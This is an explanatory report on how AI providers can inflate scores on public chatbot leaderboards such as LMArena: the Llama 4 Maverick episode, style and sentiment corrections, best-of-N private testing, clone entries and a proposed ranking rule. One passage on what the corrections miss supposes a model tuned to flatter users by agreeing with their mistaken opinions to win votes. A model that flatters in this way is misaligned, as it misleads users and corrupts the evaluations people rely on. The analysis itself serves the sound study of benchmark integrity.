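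## Tuning to voters' taste in style, and corrections for it

An arena's results depend on its voters as well as its prompts. Voters have tastes in how an answer looks and sounds, and a provider can tune a model to those tastes without having seen any arena prompts. It can make answers longer, add headings and lists, or use a warmer tone and emoji. Voters' taste in style affects almost every battle, while any one stock test question appears in only a few, so even a slight advantage in style can help a model as much as training on those questions.

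### The Llama 4 Maverick case

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 points on the arena (quoted in Willison, 2025). That score put it in second place. But Meta published the weights of a different version. The Decoder (2025) reported that several testers found large differences between the arena's Maverick and the one available elsewhere, even when they used the system prompt (standing instructions to a model) that Meta recommended.

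The arena version wrote in a showy style. In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, someone asked it the time, and it replied with bold text, emoji and a bulleted list of options but never answered the question.

On 8 April Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that anyone could read the answers. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta had not interpreted the rules as Arena expected, and should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also added the public version of Maverick to the site. Within days that version ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

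This drop of 30 places shows that the score in Meta's announcement was a poor guide to the model that people could download. Style may not explain the whole drop, because the two versions may also have differed in how often they were right.

Arena promised in its statement to update its policies. Under its current policies, a provider that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can re-evaluate it.

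People at Meta have given conflicting accounts. Soon after the launch, an executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, Neowin reported. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed other people's trouble reproducing the results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Those differences can't explain the gap in the arena, since Meta's own announcement had described the arena entry as a separate version.

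Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reported. He also said in the interview that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta's direction, but his account on this point fits what Meta had published.

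### How style control works

Arena's researchers already had a correction for style when Maverick appeared. They had noticed that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates how much voters reward certain features of style and removes that effect from the models' scores.

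For each answer in a battle, the software counts the tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text. It then works out a proportional difference for each feature:

(count in A's answer − count in B's answer) / (count in A's answer + count in B's answer)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives about 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The software rescales these differences so that the features are comparable, which gives four numbers per battle, z₁ to z₄. They go into the Bradley–Terry formula beside the strengths a and b:

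P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each γ is a style coefficient, which measures how much voters reward that feature. The software fits these coefficients together with the models' strengths, then ranks the models by strength alone. In the 2024 data, length mattered far more than the other features, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

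Suppose model A's answers are one unit longer than model B's on the rescaled measure, with the same formatting. If the models are equally strong, A wins 1/(1 + e^−0.249) of their battles, or 56.2%. The ordinary fit would give A a 43-point lead. With style control, length accounts for the whole lead and the two models tie. If A won 60% of the battles instead, its lead would be 70 points in the ordinary fit and 27 with style control.

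The method can separate length from strength only because lengths vary from one battle to the next. Sometimes the model that is usually brief writes the longer answer, and if it wins more often in those battles, that is evidence that voters like length. If model A's answers were always longer than model B's by the same proportion, the votes between them would be equally consistent with A being stronger and with voters preferring longer answers.

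### How the ranks moved

LMSYS ran the fit with different sets of features. These were some of the resulting ranks on the overall leaderboard:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

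The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had tied for sixth place with much larger models but fell well behind them once the fit included style. On hard prompts, full style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini from fourth to 11th.

The results also depend on which features the researchers control for. Claude 3 Opus rises eight places when they control for formatting alone, but only six when they add length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the formatting coefficients include part of the effect of length when the fit omits it. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added.

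A rival arena has found a similar taste for length. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its opponent won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. (Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, according to Particle.news. The public Maverick still came 12th of 13 models on Scale's leaderboard.)

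Style control is now the default on Arena's main text leaderboard. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026), a page that tracks Arena's scores, lists it as the default view for 28 October 2026, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,527 points on 22 November are probably a style-controlled score. On its search leaderboard, Arena went back to showing scores without style control by default in August 2025, because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently.

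### Warmth and emoji

The Decoder reported that the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth with style control on. Either the model had real strengths that the public version lacked, or it pleased voters in ways that style control's four features didn't capture. Two weeks after its statement about Maverick, Arena published an extension called sentiment control, which accounts for some of these other ways of pleasing voters.

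Sentiment control adds the number of emoji and a label for the answer's tone to the regression, in the same way as length. One of Google's Gemini models reads each conversation and assigns one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", with instructions to ignore what the user wrote. When Arena included these features, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. A positive tone still helped when the researchers left out the formatting features.

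Arena also compared answers by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%, perhaps because some visitors ask a model to "roast" them and enjoy the result. These win rates aren't adjusted for differences between models, so if the models that write more positively are also better, part of the 64% comes from quality.

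Arena said in April 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) mentions tone as something that can sway voters, but doesn't specify whether the current default corrects for tone or emoji.

### What these corrections miss

A provider can respond to style control by tuning its model for features that the correction leaves out. For example, an answer might agree with a user's mistaken opinion in a calm, neutral tone. This flattery could win votes without changing the answer's length, formatting, emoji count or tone label.

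Waiting time may be another such feature. Scale's researchers found that voters preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggested that people take a delay as a sign of deeper thought. Scale includes loading time in its style control, but it isn't among the features that LMSYS or Arena described.

Each coefficient is also an average over all kinds of prompts. Extra length may win many votes on requests for travel advice and lose votes on requests for a one-line answer. A provider that made its model wordier only where visitors like it would gain more than the average coefficient corrects for. Such differences seem to exist, since one set of style coefficients didn't suit both the search leaderboard and ordinary chat.

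### What they take away from good models

Style control can also penalise a model for something that makes its answers better. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning on a hard question. The reasoning makes the answer longer and may make it more accurate. If correct answers tend to be long for this reason, style control attributes to length some votes that were actually won by accuracy, and removes their effect from the model's score.

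Something like this may have happened to the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before it answers. It fell from second place to seventh on Scale's leaderboard when the researchers controlled only for loading time. The drop was fair if voters mistook slowness for depth, but the correction removed deserved credit if the extra time produced better answers. Scale's data support the first explanation for most prompts, since the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones only on harder questions.

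Style can also be useful in itself. A recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list, and a nervous beginner may learn more from a friendly explanation. Arena wrote in July 2026 that rewarding style is not a mistake, because good communication matters in chat. People who use a model get its style along with its content, so someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions might reasonably look at the ranking without style control. The style-controlled ranking estimates which model would win if the answers were equally long and formatted the same way.

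Researchers could test how much of voters' taste for length is a taste for better content by randomly showing them either a short or a long version of the same answer. LMSYS planned trials of this kind in 2024 because its regression could only use the answers that models happened to write. Such trials would be hard to do cleanly because the short version might also sound less knowledgeable. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that asking a model for one trait of style changes others too.

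### Do voters reward wrong answers?

A taste for style does the most harm when it leads people to choose a wrong answer. Surge examined 500 votes from Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, a visitor preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

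The 52% figure is hard to interpret, partly because Arena's visitors can declare a tie or mark both answers as bad instead of picking a winner. With four options, two careful people could often disagree about a close battle. If Surge's reviewers and the visitors both had to pick a winner, two people choosing at random would disagree half the time, so the figure would mean that Arena's votes contain no information about quality as Surge judges it. Surge doesn't say in its article how it chose the 500 votes or what options its reviewers had. It also has a commercial reason to find fault with free public votes, because it sells the work of paid evaluators.

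An earlier check by Chiang and colleagues gave a much better result. Experts judged a sample of battles, looking up facts where necessary, and agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other only slightly more often. But Chiang and colleagues ran the arena, and they used battles between GPT-4 Turbo and clearly weaker models, in which the better answer is often easy to see. Voters probably do worse when two leading models give polished answers that differ in one fact.

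A controlled study, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2025), supports Surge's general concern. Wu and Aji had a model write answers with deliberate flaws, then asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. So the problem isn't limited to careless volunteers, and switching to AI judges wouldn't necessarily solve it. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that AI judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of a model's quality, such as knowledge and safety.

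Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically unusual, so Surge's further complaint that it has no quality control is too strong. The filter is meant to catch people who vote arbitrarily. It would do little about a visitor who reads both answers, believes the wrong one and votes for it.

### Checking the facts directly

In July 2026 Arena introduced a factuality ranking, which tests answers for errors instead of treating style as a warning sign. The company takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims checkable on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the fact-check, and a wider gap counts as a clearer win.

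Arena then fits one set of strengths to the votes and the fact-checks together. Leaving out a small technical term, the software minimises

0.75 × (penalty from the votes) + 0.25 × (penalty from the fact-checks)

Arena set the weight of the fact-checks at 25% so that a model that often makes false claims can't reach the top, however much people like it. Arena didn't set the weight higher because the fact-checks are pedantic, and a model could do well on them by saying almost nothing.

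The company has checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles. Answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true, or about two false claims for every three answers. Models that people liked more were only slightly more accurate. As the weight on factuality rises, OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok models gain or hold steady, while Claude and Gemini models fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall a long way.

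The weak relationship between popularity and accuracy was measured across whole models, not individual battles. A better test of Surge's claim would be how often visitors chose the less accurate of two answers. Arena could calculate this, since it has votes and fact-checks for the same battles.

Providers could also tune for the fact-checks. Because the score averages over claims, a model could improve it by padding its answers with obvious facts. It could also make vaguer statements that nobody can check. If only one answer in a battle contains checkable claims, the other gets a tie when those claims are true and a win when they are false. The votes should limit vagueness, since people tend to dislike evasive answers, but voters might like padding. Providers have little reason to try this for now, because the factuality ranking launched as an option that visitors had to switch on.

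## Testing many private variants and releasing the best one

A provider can also raise its score without tuning a model to the arena. Training usually produces several candidate versions, which may differ in their data, their settings or only the random numbers used. The provider can enter them all as private variants under anonymous labels, then release the one that scores highest and withdraw the rest. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants tested. It tends to make the published score too high even when every vote is honest.

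### Why the highest score is usually too high

A variant's measured score is its true strength plus some luck in the prompts, opponents and voters it happened to get. For a single variant, good and bad luck are equally likely, so the score is right on average. But the highest of several scores is likely to be too high. Suppose a provider enters the same model twice. Each score has a 50% chance of falling below the true value, so both do so only 25% of the time, and the higher one is too high the other 75%. With ten copies, the highest score is too high about 99.9% of the time.

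The size of the excess depends on how noisy the scores are. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues work this out for evenly matched opponents. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the luck, is 2/√n in units of Bradley–Terry strength, where n is the number of votes. On the chess-like scale it is

standard error = (2 / √n) × (400 / ln 10) ≈ 347 / √n points.

With 3,000 votes, that is about 6.3 points. The highest of 50 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the middle, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points more than it should. The same calculation gives these average excesses, in points:

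| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

A provider testing ten variants gains more from cutting the votes per variant from 3,000 to 1,000 than from testing another 40.

Singh and colleagues give a higher figure for 50 variants, 17.7 points, because they multiply the standard error by √(2 ln N). That formula is an upper limit, and the true average approaches it only slowly as N grows. Arena gives a lower figure, about 11 points, from a simulation that started with real battle data. The calculation above assumes even matches and no ties, so its result needn't match Arena's exactly.

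An excess of 14 points is enough to change ranks. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that Arena's top model had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place, which corresponds to a lead of 56 points. The 14 points gained by luck from choosing the best scorer among 50 identical variants would cover a quarter of that lead.

Arena's estimate also depends on each variant having 3,000 votes. In the same reply, Arena wrote that it had been listing pre-tested models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. With 2,000 votes each, the top score among 50 variants would be about 17 points too high. At Arena's current minimum of 1,000 votes, it would be 25 points too high, which is almost the whole gap between first and tenth place in the table for 16 to 22 November 2026.

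### The variants Meta tested before Llama 4

Arena doesn't publish which developers are testing which models, so Singh and colleagues used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. The script asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. From the answers, the team attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. A smaller search of Arena's vision leaderboard found another 16 from Meta. The team found no private variants from academic laboratories.

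A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of the private entries were experimental systems from Arena itself, and most of those identified themselves as ChatGPT. The researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta, but for seven of them, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, they had only 18 identifying answers in total. Without those seven, the count would still be 20. The count of 27 could also be too low, because the researchers could not identify the makers of another 14 private models.

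Companies were probably testing private variants before the search began. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI replaced it on 20 November, and Google retook the lead the next day with a different version of Gemini. Singh and colleagues argue that a company could hardly reach the top twice in a week unless it was testing several versions at once.

With 27 variants, Meta had plenty of opportunity to select, but the researchers could not tell how it used that opportunity because they had no access to the variants' scores. Some of the 27 may have been candidates for other Llama 4 models, in which case fewer were candidates for Maverick. If all 27 had been identical copies with 3,000 votes each, luck would have added about 13 points to the best score.

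In the abstract of the conference version, Singh and colleagues describe a provider that tested 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position". But the version of Maverick that ranked second was not the one whose weights Meta released.

### Two trials with Aya Vision

Cohere's researchers also tried private testing in March 2025, when they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that works with images and text, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

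Arena objected that the paper left out the confidence intervals, which Arena had given to the researchers. The intervals were ±27 for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower score, which Arena puts at 1,054. Hays and colleagues also note that the intervals overlap. With intervals this wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a third of the time, so the result is not evidence of a fault in Arena's scoring.

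The trial still illustrates how selection works. A provider that saw both scores and published the higher one would have gained from chance, even though the intervals overlap. But the trial exaggerates the gain a provider could expect from two copies in a full test. Intervals this wide suggest roughly 600 votes for one copy and 1,200 for the other, and the scores would probably have been closer with 3,000 votes each.

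The team also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had reached the final round of Cohere's selection, and each slightly beat the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. If these scores were about as noisy as those of the 8B copies, luck alone would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time. Voters probably did prefer one version. But the paper calls the two figures the "extreme ends" of the scores obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

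### Where the 100 points came from

The most widely repeated figure in the dispute is a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. It came from a computer simulation, although The Decoder reported it as a result of controlled experiments. Singh and colleagues drew the true scores of N variants from a bell curve centred on 1,200 points and kept the highest. They did this 100 times for each N from 1 to 50 and averaged the results.

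The paper gives two figures for the outcome that can't both come from one simulation. The summary of findings in the revised version of May 2025 still gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while an appendix gives 50 points from 20 for the same chart. The best of 10 draws lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 100 points implies that the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 65. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of 27.

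*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the chart from Arena's side, objects that the gain depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose. The objection is correct. The researchers didn't measure how much real variants differ, so neither 100 nor 50 points is an estimate of what any provider gained.

Another problem with using the chart as evidence of inflated scores is that the simulation, as the paper's main text describes it, contains no voting noise. The variant it selects really is the strongest, and its score is accurate. The simulation assumes that the variants differ in strength, contrary to Arena's early criticism, reported by The Decoder, that it assumes they are equal. The chart therefore shows the gain from choosing a version that arena voters really do prefer, which is separate from the gain from luck.

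### How much is luck and how much is real

The appendix to the revised paper includes both. Each variant's measured score is the average for its family, plus a real difference, plus luck. In one of the examples there, the real differences have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The combined spread is then

√(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21 points.

The best of 50 such variants would score about 47 points above the family's average. (Singh and colleagues give about 56, again from the simpler formula.) On average, real differences account for 20²/21², or about 91%, of this lead, which is about 43 points, and luck accounts for the other 4. Luck adds less here than the 14 points it adds among identical variants, because real differences mostly determine which variant scores highest.

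Fresh votes, meaning those cast after the provider chose which variant to release, remove only the part of the score that came from luck. Arena says the effect shrinks gradually, which suggests that the test votes stay in the data used to fit the score. If so, a 14-point excess from 3,000 test votes would fall to about 9 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to about 3 after 12,000. Scoring the released model on fresh votes alone would remove the excess immediately, but the confidence interval would be wider in the first weeks.

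The other 43 points would stay, since new visitors would go on preferring the chosen variant. Singh and colleagues call this part selection bias too, and stress that it never vanishes. The term doesn't fit well, because these points reflect a real preference among arena voters, which is what the arena is meant to measure. Arena says in the technical note that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". In a statement that The Decoder quoted, the company added that it is good if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

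This is a fair defence only if the variant that wins in the arena is also better elsewhere. Suppose the variants differ as much in other uses as they do in the arena, and the correlation between a variant's strength in the arena and its strength elsewhere is r. A variant that is really 43 points above average in the arena will be about 43 × r points above average elsewhere. If r is 1, the provider has found a better model and deserves its rank, but if r is 0.5, about half of the 43 points come from overfitting to the arena, even though the provider never trained on an arena prompt.

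Estimating r would require arena scores and outside results for every variant in a family, which providers keep private. The arena scored the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B up to 38 points apart, although the researchers describe neither as better across Cohere's benchmarks. This hints that r is low, but one pair isn't enough to establish it. In the October 2026 experiment with ten AI agents, gains in human ratings also had no clear relation to gains on benchmarks, so a high r can't be assumed.

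### Whether the testing was secret

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any provider may test as many variants as the system can handle. It said large laboratories enter more because they develop more. Arena also counted nine private tests for Cohere itself since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

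The policy that LMSYS (2024) published in March already described anonymous testing and allowed providers to receive their results privately or withdraw a model early. But Arena promised in the same reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, so the older policy evidently hadn't made this clear. A small laboratory could have read it without realising that it could enter 27 models at once. Cohere's researchers learned of the practice in talks with Arena that began in November 2024, after they asked why one of their models appeared so rarely in battles.

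Arena also pointed out in its defense that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, replied that this misses the main complaint. The rule stops a provider from quoting one variant's score for another, but the provider can still look at all the scores before deciding which variant to release.

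Singh and colleagues concede in their revised appendix that the bias from testing identical copies, which comes from luck, disappears with enough votes. But in their NeurIPS slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues still present the Aya Vision trials as evidence that retracting scores lets providers push their scores upwards, and they describe the identical copies as "the most conservative case".

### How Arena changed its rules

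Arena's first remedy was to label some scores "provisional". In its policy of 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) said it would apply the label if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel, and keep it until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The same policy put in writing for the first time that all providers may test several variants.

A provider could stay within the threshold and avoid the label by testing exactly ten variants, although the best of ten identical models with 3,000 votes each scores about 10 points too high. It could also test five batches of ten, one after another, because the rule counted only parallel tests.

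On 18 September 2025 Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag that closed both gaps. It applies to any model tested anonymously before its public release, however many variants the provider tried. The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but Arena no longer says how many that is, so outsiders can't check whether the tag is removed too soon.

By spring 2026 the policy also dealt with the problem Maverick had exposed. It required written confirmation that the tested and released models were identical, with removal as the penalty. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, a provider that wants a score before a model's official release must also publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score, and must keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days.

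The policy requires this confirmation only for early scores. A model that a provider tests anonymously and then releases in the usual way gets the preliminary tag, but the policy mentions no written promise. The policy also doesn't explain how Arena would notice a difference between the tested model and the released one. Anyone can run a model with published weights and compare its answers, but a model available only on its maker's servers is harder to check. The April text also let the provider of a public model choose the system prompt for its arena test, which could make the model behave differently there. Arena has since removed that sentence.

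None of these rules prevents best-of-N selection, because a provider can release the winning variant exactly as tested. The preliminary tag warns readers about luck but doesn't change the score or rank. A new model gets most of its press coverage when it enters the list, which is also when its score contains the most luck, because it has few or no fresh votes.

Under Arena's current policy, a provider can't pause or stop the test of a public model once it begins, and Arena publishes the score. A private test runs until the score is stable or the provider withdraws the variant, and only the provider sees the result. The written policy doesn't bar a provider from withdrawing a variant that scores poorly at first and entering the same model again under a new label. Each new entry would give the model another chance to get a high score by luck.

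### Limiting the tests or publishing them

Singh and colleagues want Arena to limit private variants, and suggest a maximum of three per provider at a time. They would apply the limit to the whole company because outsiders cannot verify which type of model is behind an anonymous entry.

A limit reduces both kinds of gain. The best of three identical variants with 3,000 votes each would score about 5 points too high on average, compared with 14 for the best of 50. In the example where the variants really differ, the chosen one would score about 18 points above the family's average instead of 47. However, testing three variants and then three more would easily get around a limit on simultaneous tests. The researchers also propose a cap for each model launch, which would prevent this if Arena could decide which variants belong to which launch.

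With only three entries, providers would learn less about their models. They would have fewer chances to discover, for example, that one version handles Portuguese badly or refuses harmless requests. Arena could partly make up for this by offering feedback from a separate pool of voters whose votes never affect the ranking.

Their other main proposal is to ban retraction, so that every variant's score stays on the leaderboard permanently, even if the provider never releases it. They also want providers to disclose how many variants they tested before a launch. Willison asked for a simpler version, a footnote beside the top model listing how many variants its maker had tried and the scores of those it didn't release.

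Publishing every variant's score would let readers estimate how much of the winner's lead is real, though it wouldn't lower the winner's rank. Suppose a provider tested 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, and their scores had a standard deviation of 6 points. Luck alone would produce about that much spread, so the winner is probably no better than the variants' average. If the standard deviation were 21 points, about 91% of the winner's lead over that average would be real. Publishing only the number of variants would also help, because readers could estimate roughly the most that luck could have added to the winner's score.

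Singh and colleagues see no scientific justification for letting providers hide scores, but providers have commercial reasons to object to disclosure. A list of failed variants would reveal something about a laboratory's progress to competitors, and some companies might stop testing unfinished models on LMArena. LMArena could avoid most of these problems by publishing only the number of variants and the spread of their scores. In May 2025 it reserved the right to release data on models that never reached the leaderboard, but it would label them "anonymous", so readers could not count each company's variants.

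A complete ban on retraction could also create a new problem, because a provider with 27 near-identical models would then have 27 permanent places on the public leaderboard and 27 chances to come first.

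## Entering near-identical models, and a ranking rule that removes the gain

A provider can also enter identical or nearly identical copies of one model, called clones, as separate competitors on the public leaderboard, where every score is shown. Two versions saved late in the same training run work about as well as exact copies. Public variants, like private ones, have no fixed limit, according to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

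### What another copy changes

Suppose ten providers each enter one model, and all ten models are equally good. Luck decides the order, so each provider has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model, it has 5 of the 14 entries and its chance rises to about 36%. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect, because each copy has its own chance of a lucky score. Like the luck in private testing, the effect would disappear with unlimited votes.

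A clone also changes the competition by giving every other model a new opponent. This "new competitor" effect can help or hurt the provider's original model, but it is usually small. The Bradley–Terry fit accounts for each opponent's strength, so losing to a strong clone lowers a model's score only slightly. In an arena with hundreds of models, battles against one clone are also a small part of each model's record. Neither factor reduces the extra chance of a lucky score, so that chance usually outweighs the change in competition.

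### When cloning pays

Hays and colleagues prove that entering one more copy of a model helps its provider under certain conditions. They assume that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that providers care only about coming first, either overall or on a narrower leaderboard such as the one for open-weight models. The model must have a real chance of winning a leaderboard that matters to its provider, because a copy of a hopeless model is also hopeless. There must also be a real chance that none of the provider's models wins that leaderboard, since otherwise the provider doesn't need another copy. Finally, the arena must have enough models and enough votes per pair to keep the new-competitor effect small.

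The condition about votes is consistent with clones benefiting from noise, because fewer models have an uncertain chance of coming first as votes accumulate. Cloning is most effective when rivals are so close that even a fair number of votes can't separate them.

One step in the proof overstates the gain. It assumes that the chance of both copies beating all the rivals is no higher than it would be if the two events were independent. But the copies face the same rivals, so both benefit when those rivals are unlucky. With ten equal providers, the proof's inequality would give a provider with two copies at least a 19% chance of coming first. The true figure is 2 in 11, or about 18%, which is still higher than the 10% chance with a single model.

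Hays and colleagues simulated new votes to measure how many places a model gains from clones, treating Arena's scores of 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They gave each model one to five clones and recorded the rank of its best copy. On the Coding, Expert and Multiturn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single clone lifted some models by about eight places on average. Each additional clone helped less than the one before. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair.

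The models that gained most had many others just above them. The best models gained little, partly because a model that never falls below third place can rise by two places at most. Arena doesn't allow ties, so even a lucky one-point lead moves a clone up a place. The rank spread shown beside the rank would usually show that the lead means little.

### How You-Rank-We-Rank works

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, under which each provider has to rank its own models.

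1. Each provider lists its models from best to worst.
2. The arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes as usual.
3. The arena goes down each provider's list and gives every model the lowest score found so far, counting the model's own.
4. It ranks all the models by these corrected scores. Ties within a provider follow that provider's list.

Suppose a provider enters two copies of one model and a smaller model, and a rival's model scores 1,505.

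| Provider's list | Score from the votes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 1,498 | 1,498 |
| Copy 2 | 1,512 | 1,498 |
| Small model | 1,470 | 1,470 |

In an ordinary ranking, copy 2 comes first with 1,512 points. Under this rule, both copies receive the lower of their two scores because the votes rank them in the opposite order from the provider's list, and the rival wins. If copy 1 had been lucky instead, it would have kept its 1,512 points and come first. But the provider had to order its list before knowing which copy would be lucky. Its best corrected score is always the score of the model at the top of its list, so entering a second copy doesn't improve its chance of a high score.

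Using the lowest score matters because averaging would still reward cloning. The machine learning conference ICML tried a similar scheme in peer review, in which authors ranked their own papers, but it in effect averaged the scores that contradicted an author's ranking. With averaging, the provider's best score would be 1,512 if the listed copy was the lucky one and 1,505 if it wasn't. The average of those is 1,508.5, compared with 1,505 for a single copy.

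You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't require the arena to detect clones, which would be hard when a model's weights are secret and its maker can alter each copy slightly.

### How much gain remains

The new-competitor effect remains under this rule. Hays and colleagues state that a provider can gain at most an amount proportional to 1/√s from doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, where s is the number of votes per pair of models. For a provider that cares about one leaderboard, the gain is an increase in its chance of coming first. Going from 25 votes per pair to 100 would halve the limit. Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 averaged about 100 votes per pair, though they weren't spread evenly.

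The detailed proof adds a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of models, and more votes don't reduce this term. The proof also leaves the constants unspecified, so it can't show whether the remaining gain at 100 votes per pair is one percentage point or ten. In the simulations, which are a better guide, the average gain from cloning under the new rule was close to zero, although a few models in the crowded middle of the table still rose by up to about two places.

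Even without clones, the rule produced a ranking closer to the true one than the ordinary ranking was in all six arenas that Hays and colleagues simulated. When providers know their models' true order, the rule can't increase the largest error in any model's score.

### When a provider's list is wrong

Providers often won't know the true order of their models. In IT之家's table for 16 to 22 November 2026, six Anthropic models had scores between 1,501 and 1,506. If Anthropic had listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, the rule would have cut Claude Opus 5.5 from 1,506 points to Fable's 1,503. That would be an error if voters really prefer Opus 5.5, and more votes would never correct it under the basic rule.

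Hays and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the providers' lists. With about 300 models, the lists had between 30 and 400 pairs in the wrong order. The rule still beat the ordinary ranking in most cases, and lost its advantage only when there were about as many wrongly ordered pairs as models.

They also suggest a version that follows a provider's list only where the confidence intervals of two models overlap. Once there are enough votes to separate the models, the votes determine their order. Providers could also use private tests to help order their models, provided the public score uses only fresh votes.

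A provider might also knowingly misreport the order of its models. Suppose its best model is closed and its second-best is open-weight, and it mainly wants to win the open-weight leaderboard. If it lists the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model drags down the open one, so it can benefit from listing the open model first. Hays and colleagues show that this benefit fades as votes accumulate. Applying the correction separately on each leaderboard removes the benefit entirely if the provider enters each model only once. But two models might then appear in opposite orders on the main leaderboard and another leaderboard.

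### Ways round the rule, and who uses it

The guarantee covers a ranking made once, with every list fixed in advance, but real arenas add models all the time. A provider could enter a clone, wait for its score, then enter another at the top of its list, and repeat this until one scored well by luck. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is hard to fix because a provider with a better new model needs to be able to put it first.

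The rule also works only if the arena knows which models to group together. A provider that entered a clone through a cooperating company would have two separate lists and two chances.

Hays and colleagues presented their work at ICML in 2026 and don't report any arena using the rule. Under its current policy, Arena doesn't ask providers to rank their models and doesn't limit the number of near-identical public entries. It can retire a model from battles when a newer one in the same series appears, which could keep near-copies from accumulating if Arena used this power consistently.

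### Lifting a model with copies of another

A provider can also benefit by entering copies of a different model, which Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues call strategic nomination in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026). To lift model A above model B, someone enters copies of a third model, C, that does worse against A than against B.

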